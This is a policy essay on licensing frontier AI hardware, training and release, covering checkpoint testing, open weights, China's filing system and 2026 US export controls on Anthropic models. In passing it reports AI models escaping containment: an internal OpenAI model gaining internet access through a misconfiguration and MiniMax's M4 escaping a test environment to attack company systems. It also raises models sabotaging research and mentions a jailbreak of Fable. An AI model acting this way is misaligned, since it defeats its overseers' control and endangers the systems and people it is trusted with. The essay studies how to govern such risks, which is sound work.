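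The same growth would make a fixed hardware threshold apply more widely, much as it does with training thresholds. If a new chip were five times as fast as the common chip of 2023, 150 of them would reach the BIS threshold instead of 750. Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that capacity to run AI agents has grown even faster, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, though it expects the pace to slow. An operator below the threshold can therefore run more copies of a stolen or open-weight model each year.

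A developer might also spread its training across data centres with different owners, none of which would see the whole run. This is technically harder because chips training a frontier model have to exchange data constantly, and links between distant sites are slower than those inside one building. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could use encrypted connections to prove which others they are working with, and even limit how many can be joined together. A simpler remedy is to make every operator report its large tenants to the same regulator, which could add up each tenant's computing use. Neither remedy does much to control the running of a finished model, since copies can run in different places with hardly any communication.

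Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented", citing better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market. It also predicts that small models will become more valuable. These are strong reasons not to rely on hardware controls alone, but they do not rule out a hardware licence meant mainly to secure large sites and show officials who could be training a frontier model. Even a regulator that found only half of the unlicensed clusters would make an illegal training run a bad investment for a company that has to raise billions of dollars openly.

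For most people who use computing, the burden depends on where the law sets the threshold. A university with 64 chips has less than a tenth of the number the BIS threshold allows, but it would be much closer to the 100-chip threshold of ControlAI's compute licence. A student renting eight chips for a weekend could give a name and a payment card, as cloud customers do now, and only tenants with hundreds of chips would have to explain their plans. Exemptions like the one for recommender systems would spare some large users with no interest in frontier AI. But each exemption requires the operator to know what its customer is computing, and a customer training a forbidden model would have an incentive to describe it as a recommender system.

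## Licensing the training of models

Most manufacturers can build a prototype without approval and need it only to sell the product. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that approval at release might come too late for frontier models, and later proposals start from their case for a development licence. Someone can steal or leak a model before its release. Paid testers and the developer's own staff also use a model well before its launch, so there is no clear point at which development ends and deployment begins. And a company might never release a model, but use it privately to produce inventions that it then sells.

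Leaks were already a practical problem. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

American law already controls some dangerous research. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it can be tested and must fly under restrictions. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, undergo security checks and admit inspectors, even if they never sell anything. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the riskiest AI work and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

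Events since then have strengthened the argument. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in took place inside OpenAI. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September 2026 another internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and that the company paused some training while it improved its safeguards. On theft, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) cites press reports that outside security researchers got into Anthropic's systems.

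Companies now also use their models to help build the next ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises the possibility that such a model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims. A regulator that examined only released models might never examine the one that did this.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of dangerous models, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. By November he wanted it to be able to block training as well.

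### The application and its checkpoints

No government issues development licences for AI, so the procedure below combines parts of several proposals with inferences about how they would have to work. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 of the AI chips widely used in 2023. The run would take about 87 days at 40 per cent of peak speed and cost a little over $400 million at $2 per chip-hour.

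The developer would submit a plan naming the cluster, the size of the model, the training data and any later training stages. The developer would also predict what the model would be able to do, and say which test results would show the prediction was wrong. Anderljung and colleagues would also require a risk assessment before each new run and a register of safety incidents.

The security arrangements would cover who can copy the weights, how the company vets those people, and which outside systems the model can reach. Lorica reports that OpenAI has described cutting off live internet access to its training environment, adding several layers of isolation, and using its strongest models to test the defences. A licence could require measures like these.

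Developers routinely save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the law might require developers to test these checkpoints, in case a dangerous ability emerges before training ends. Capabilities tend to rise with each doubling of compute, so it would make sense to test at an eighth, a quarter and a half of the planned total. In the example, these tests would fall on about days 11, 22 and 43.

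The licence would have to specify whether training stops during the tests. A five-day stop would leave $24 million worth of chip time idle, unless the developer had other work for the chips. If training continued, the developer would complete almost another 6 per cent of the run before the results arrived. A reasonable compromise would let training continue during the early tests, but require a stop at the halfway point or after any surprising result. Testers would also have to give each copy some of the later training planned for the finished model, because without it the copy may not show everything the finished model could do.

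Someone must also have the authority to halt a training run. The law could let an inspector stop a run for a few days, after which the head of the regulator would have to confirm the order in writing and the developer could appeal. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process so that it avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any process can avoid disputed calls while risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the power to order a halt, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

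If the regulator refuses to let training continue past a checkpoint, a partly trained model remains on the cluster, and most proposals do not say what should happen to it. ControlAI would let the regulator delete the systems of developers that break its rules. Deletion prevents theft of the weights, but the developer would still have the data and code to train the model again. Keeping a sealed copy would protect the developer's investment during an appeal, or the regulator could let the developer keep the model on an isolated cluster for safety research. In either case, the law would have to license possession of the weights as well as training, as it does with dangerous germs, so that the duty to guard them continued after training stopped.

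### Judging a model that does not exist

When a developer applies for a development licence, the regulator has no model to test and must rely on forecasts. Developers can forecast pretraining loss best. This measures how poorly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. If the model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its loss over *n* tokens is

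*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A typical scaling law relates the loss to training compute, *C*:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *E* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, and *a* and *b* are constants. The developer trains a series of small models, estimates the constants from the results and calculates the expected loss of the large model.

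A regulator cares more about what the model will be able to do, which is much harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on individual tasks closely followed a linear scaling law only 39 per cent of the time. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It proposes a law that predicts test scores directly from training compute, and tests it in 130 experiments on twelve common benchmarks. The experiments used models with up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of training data. By the usual formula, a run of that size takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 1/2,800 of the American threshold. The law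 may not hold for runs so much larger, and the benchmarks cover subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics, not weapons.

Another approach is to compare the planned model with existing ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when those capabilities were hard to predict. A regulator could therefore look at what older models with the new model's forecast loss can do. This would work well for a company catching up with its rivals, but not for the leader, whose next model should have a lower loss than any existing model.

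A regulator who extrapolated from past trends in early 2026 would have underestimated how fast OpenAI's models were about to improve. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI may have forecast this much better, since it knew what new methods it was using. A regulator would therefore need the results of a developer's small experiments, and preferably the power to repeat some of them.

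*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient methods. Every developer would have to use the same test data and keep it out of training. Even then, the figure would indicate a model's general ability but not whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

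Such rough forecasts can help a regulator decide how well a developer must guard a training run and how often to test the model, but cannot show that the finished model will be safe. The regulator should therefore make the initial permission provisional and leave the main decisions to the checkpoints. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations. A licence could enforce this by limiting how far the forecast loss may fall below that of the last model to pass its tests.

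### Continual updates and internal use

For several years, developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this made the industry relatively transparent and predictable, because regulators could track the compute and energy that large runs required. But a developer can now pretrain a model once and keep improving it for months with reinforcement learning, new data and better tools. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), work after pretraining often brings out hidden abilities, so models with similar training compute can perform very differently.

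A licence for the original run would not cover these later gains. The law might require a new review whenever the model's ability has risen by a set amount since the last one, whatever the cause, rather than a licence for every update. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring progress with a common index that combines many tests, including some private ones that developers could not prepare for.

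Developers also do much of their research outside any single large training run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for research into more capable models and 19 per cent to serve customers. They would have auditors verify these shares and would cap the share used for research, much as California's SB 27 proposes. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. With a cap, officials would not have to judge each model, but a company could still train a dangerous one within its limit.

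Internal deployment is harder to regulate than release because it has no obvious starting date and people outside the company don't see it. Staff may give a model access to source code and training systems that no customer would reach. Some proposals would require several months of public use before a company could use a model for its own research, but according to Lorica, public use would probably not reveal the dangers of this kind of access.

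A law that controlled only release could make the problem worse, because a company could avoid the regulator by not releasing its best model. Westover warns that people outside the company would then know less about what the most advanced models can do. A development licence could set separate conditions for each internal use. The regulator might first allow the developer only to test the model on an isolated cluster, then to let staff use it for ordinary work, and finally to let it help build its successor.

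### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation. He rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) summarises all five principles and says the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

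| Principle | What it would require | Closest part of a development licence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, covering alignment, monitoring and security; public disclosure of serious incidents | The application, but with no wait for approval |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or testers they license; government power to block releases, internal use and training that pose an unacceptable risk | Tests at checkpoints, and the power to order a halt |
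| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who check that safety measures are adequate and work as described | Resident inspectors |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model may help improve future frontier models; an agency could lengthen it | A condition on internal use |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that a company may not pass, in training or deployment, without matching gains in safety and security | The standard for passing a checkpoint |

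Amodei's second principle differs from licensing mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. A company could go ahead with training unless the government blocked it, whereas under licensing it would have to wait for approval. The veto in the 2024 Senate bill has the same default but does not cover training. Under the second principle, a slow regulator would not delay training, but officials would have to notice a dangerous run in time to block it. The fifth principle could come close to licensing if the law required an official to confirm that safety had kept up before a company crossed a threshold.

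Amodei would keep ordinary liability alongside these rules, and complying with them would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this and on letting states pass stricter laws.

Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety and security work can continue. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the wait could grow longer. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for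 AI guardrails in new essay*).

### Delay, definitions and the risk of a rubber stamp

Some critics think these waits are much too short. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models would lead to a loss of control, so six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. Lifland's modelling, which he describes as highly uncertain, gives these median delays:

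| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement in an AI model. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement gains only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks this figure is slightly too low.

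The opposite objection is that such rules slow beneficial research. Blocking a training run delays everything the model might have done, including the medical work that Amodei says drew him to the field. A waiting period does less harm, because scientists could use a released model while its developer waited. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulation could also hold back safety research. Anthropic's exemption for safety work addresses this, but much research makes models both safer and more useful, such as work on getting them to follow instructions more reliably.

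The effect of a waiting period depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but are less certain how much this would affect the pace of new capabilities. If the effect is small, a waiting period would place little burden on developers but would also gain little time.

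Self-improvement is also difficult to define. Lorica asks whether it includes using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or having an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Amodei acknowledges that companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and make their chips' calculations more efficient. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because it restricts the newest models and leaves older ones free to do the same work. But the law would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities", and a developer could make many small improvements that each fell below that threshold. The law could prevent this by counting the total gain since the last model that completed its waiting period.

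In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says nobody yet knows how to put a slowdown in AI development into effect. He distinguishes limits on resources such as compute, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and limits on the speed of progress. He would use all three in sequence, partly because companies could easily get around limits on resources alone.

Westover's objection applies directly to development licences. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Under commercial pressure, regulators would probably approve such models on weak evidence, and the companies would continue as before with official approval. Regulators might also favour some companies over others, or halt work for so long that an adversary took the lead.

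As a stopgap, Westover suggests banning the use of any model less than six months old for AI research. Officials would need to know only when the developer made the model, not whether it was safe. But the ban would treat careful and careless developers alike, and would not prevent theft or an escape during training. Westover therefore also wants companies to secure themselves against attacks by foreign governments. A development licence could require this before a training run began.

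## Licensing the release of models

Once a developer has trained a model, officials can test the model itself instead of relying on forecasts, so a deployment licence is easier to base on evidence than a hardware or development licence. Anderljung and colleagues put deployment licences first, suggesting that governments might license the deployment of frontier models and "potentially" their development.

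### From application to withdrawal

The steps below again combine existing proposals with inferences. Suppose the developer of the 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model has finished training and wants to offer it through an API.

The developer would apply to release a particular model in a particular way. The application would identify the model's weights by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file, so that an inspector could later check that customers were getting the model officials had tested. It would also state who would have access, which tools the model could use and what safeguards would be in place, and it would include the developer's own test results and a safety case.

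Officials, or testers they approved, would need a version of the model with all its safeguards, to see what an ordinary customer would get, and a version without them, to see what someone could do after getting round them. Under the 2024 Senate bill, a developer could go ahead with the release if the regulator missed the 90-day deadline, whereas under a licensing law it would have to keep waiting. A legislature could compromise by allowing only a small release when the regulator misses its deadline.

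The regulator could attach conditions to a release instead of simply allowing or refusing it. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range from unrestricted deployment to no deployment, with release under extra safeguards in between. A cautious regulator might first allow access for 200 vetted organisations, then for paying customers, and then for the public.

A limited release provides evidence, and simple statistics show how much. If each conversation has a probability *p* of causing a serious incident, the chance of seeing no incidents in *N* conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

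*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *N*

After a million conversations without a serious incident, officials could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about three in a million. But at that rate, a public service with a billion conversations a month could cause up to 3,000 serious incidents a month.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every incident and that the first users behave like later ones. Vetted hospitals would soon discover that a model gave wrong drug doses, but hardly any vetted hospitals or banks would try to make a weapon with it. A limited release is therefore much better at revealing accidents than misuse, so the regulator would still need to pay skilled people to attack the model.

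After the wider release, the developer would watch for misuse, report serious incidents and repeat its risk assessment when someone found a new way to make the model more capable.

Suspending a model on the developer's own servers takes minutes, but a hospital may already depend on it. The regulator would need milder options, such as switching off one tool, barring new customers or moving everyone back to the previous licensed version. A licence could require the developer to keep that version ready. The regulator would withdraw a model completely only for faults that the developer could not fix or had concealed.

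### Which updates need a new licence

If every change to a model needed a 90-day review, a company that updated its model monthly would always have about three reviews open, and customers would wait months for a safety fix. The law would have to sort changes by their effect on risk, perhaps as follows.

| Change | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| Faster servers, lower prices, a new interface | No notice |
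| An urgent security fix or a stronger safeguard | Make the change at once and report it afterwards |
| Further training that leaves dangerous abilities within the range officials approved | Report the test results, with no wait |
| Further training, or longer reasoning, that takes those abilities outside the range | New licence |
| A new tool, such as the power to run code or spend money | Tests of that tool and an amended licence |
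| Publishing the weights of a model licensed only for API access | New licence |
| A new model trained from scratch | New licence |

As with repeated fine-tuning, small steps should count together, so the developer should compare each update with the version officials last tested.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, most of this procedure stops working. The regulator cannot widen access in stages, because any recipient can post a copy for everyone else. Nobody can monitor or recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards with further training, as researchers did in 2023 to a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Officials would have to make one permanent decision, allowing for what the model might be able to do with later tools. Before deciding, they should at least try to train the safeguards away and then test the model as an attacker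 would use it.

The Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published by Chinese state media, reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, found that its M4 model could break published encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. The company also found that M4 could escape a test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. It restricted some of these capabilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. MiniMax and DeepSeek have also delayed publishing the weights of their most advanced models. This amounts to staged release at the company's discretion. The restrictions on M4 may not hold for long once its weights are out, because if MiniMax merely trained the model not to use an ability,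 someone else may be able to restore it.

The case for strict licensing is that a regulator can never undo the release of a dangerous model's weights. If it wrongly holds back a safe model, it can allow the release a month later, and the public loses only a month's use of the weights. The public would lose even less under a rule that let developers publish weights only six months after API release, since people could use the model in the meantime. The regulator would gain six months of evidence, and software makers would have time to fix the flaws that the model could find.

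Supporters of open weights also argue that they improve security. A power company can run an open-weight model inside its own network and use it to search the company's code for flaws without sending that code to another firm. No supplier can cut the company off or change the model overnight. Researchers need weights to study how a model produces its answers and to test ways of making it safer. With an API, they cannot be sure they are repeating an experiment on the same model. Open models also give start-ups, universities and smaller countries an alternative to a few large suppliers, who would otherwise set the price and the terms. If an attacker can already download an equally useful model, refusing a licence mainly harms defenders.

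Much of the disagreement is therefore about what attackers can already get. The US Commerce Department concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Models have become far more capable since then, and the conclusion may not hold for a model that can break encryption.

A licensing law could compare each model with those anyone can already download. It could automatically approve the release of weights that add no serious danger, and hold back only the others. Most open releases would then go ahead without delay. But one careless release, at home or abroad, would lower the standard for every later model.

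### China's filing system

China has the main working example of requiring permission before release, apart from the US government's controls on some Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026. Article 17 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, this covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators.

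The wording comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after launch. For generative AI, officials turned the filing into a test that companies have to pass first. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the procedure together in 2024 from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers:

1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality.
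2. It submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office of the CAC accounts with which to test the model. Some lawyers said that outside agencies did the testing.
4. If officials are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
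5. Once they are satisfied, the CAC accepts the filing and publishes it. It does not publish failures.

Scholars have disagreed about what to call this filing. Angela Huyue Zhang described it as registration, while Matt Sheehan thought officials were treating it more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, call it pre-market approval. A company that skips the filing may be unable to launch, or may face fines and the removal of its product, so for public services it works as a deployment licence.

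The tests are mostly about content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover business violations, personal rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. In practice, companies may need more questions than that. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000.

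The standard also calls for at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must not refuse. The second set includes questions about China's history and political system, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

A 90 per cent pass rate may be acceptable for offensive content, where one bad answer does limited harm, but it would be useless for nerve agents, since a model could pass while giving working instructions one time in ten. None of the 31 categories is specifically about help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's escape from human control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that the existing assessments could be extended to more severe threats. The CAC would need quite different tests for that, but it already has the power to delay releases.

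Companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use an already filed model. At the end of 2025, the total number of filed services was 748, of which 446 were added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). New filings therefore rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

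China's rules on updates are fairly light. Under the standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, and Pi and colleagues report that companies must notify the authorities of changes to their filed information within ten working days. The CAC recorded 133 new filings in September and October but only one change to an existing filing, so most model updates evidently do not lead to one.

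A new use of a model can require a new filing. Apple completed a filing for its AI features on phones in July 2026 and another for tablets and laptops in November, according to ifeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). A firm that fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy must make a full filing, while a firm that only calls a filed model can register instead, according to *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, which sells services to foreign businesses.

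Companies have complained of delay and vague standards. The Decoder reported that an employee of a company in Hangzhou said testing took months. Euronews (2024) reported that another firm failed its first round for reasons it did not understand and had to guess what to change. It also found that popular chatbots declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Filings have grown, so the system has not stopped companies from launching products. But nobody outside the CAC knows how many companies gave up, or how many models the testing made better or worse.

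Xinhua reported that, in an enforcement campaign that began in April 2026, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products by early July. Failure to file was one of several offences they targeted. Huawei's app store now checks for filings, which spares officials some of the work of finding unlicensed products. But Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify the detailed technical documents companies submit.

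China is also starting to treat transferring a model differently from giving access to it. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. People abroad could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, but the controls would cover sending the underlying technology overseas. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The government seems to want control over valuable technology as much as safety, but the procedure separates API access from open weights, as a safety licence would have to.

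### India's two-week requirement

India tried to require permission without setting up a procedure for granting it. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The advisory set no compute threshold, test or deadline for a decision, and its legal force was doubtful. Start-ups and investors protested. Within days a minister said the requirement applied only to large platforms, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked for labels warning users that such models might be wrong.

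The advisory's two weeks were too short to show whether requiring permission would have made anyone safer. But its drafting had two flaws. Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so a company could not tell from the text whether it had to apply. A company that did apply would not have known what evidence to send. A legislature can settle both points beforehand.

### Dangers that arise before release

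Before releasing M4, MiniMax found in testing that the model could attack the company's own systems. A deployment licence would have come too late to protect those systems, and it also comes too late to prevent theft of the weights or dangerous internal research.

Refusing to license a model's release could encourage the developer to use it internally, because the developer would still have a large investment to recover. China's rules allow this, since they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public.

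## Government control of model releases in the United States in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models and OpenAI held one back until US officials agreed to their release. No American statute required a licence to release a model. The government relied instead on a voluntary programme and its power to control exports.

### From a voluntary programme to an order

The programme grew out of fears of hacking after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had breakthrough cybersecurity abilities. The White House drafted an executive order in response, but in late May it abruptly postponed a version nearly identical to the one later signed, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). That draft would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allowed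 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and it was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities, with no compute threshold. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other "trusted partners", whom officials would help to choose. The order sets no limit on the wait between that first release and a public one. Under section 3(c), none of these provisions may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

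The order did not penalize companies that stayed out, but lawyers at Skadden warned that these companies might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Mythos 5 or the newly released Fable 5. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

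Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which researchers at Amazon had found in Fable. David Sacks said that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

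The public evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, government testers at CAISI examined the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. But strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, and the government may have had evidence it did not disclose.

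Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June. Organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic also trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

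OpenAI had planned a public launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it offered the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly the next day.

### The unpublished framework

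The June order gave agencies 60 days to turn the programme into a formal framework. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). An official said that month that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House did not publish it.

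The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model released since August went through the framework, or what officials asked of its developer. Earlier, on 21 July, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

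There are good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret, since a test of hacking ability may show attackers where to focus. Those reasons do not justify keeping the deadlines, the procedure for disputed decisions or the rules for choosing partners secret. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies invited to the preview also had an advantage over open-source developers, most of whom were not invited.

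A second voluntary arrangement followed on 29 September, when Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It left open the possibility of making these steps law later, but gave officials no new power over releases.

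### Whether the June letter was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Its export bureau, BIS, can send one to privately tell a company that it needs a licence, effective immediately, for exports that were previously unrestricted. BIS had fairly often used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

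The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but they did not have to approve this letter. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon.

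The letter was lawful only if export law covers the models, using them counts as an export, and the rules cited permit a worldwide restriction. All three points are open to dispute.

Export law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Model weights fit this definition best, but ordinary customers never receive them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some of a model's answers could qualify, such as instructions that help someone use hacking software. However, the letter restricted the models themselves. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), notes that the letter did not identify the items for which the models supplied necessary information.

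The second point is the weakest part of the government's case. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the reply. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the export law, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

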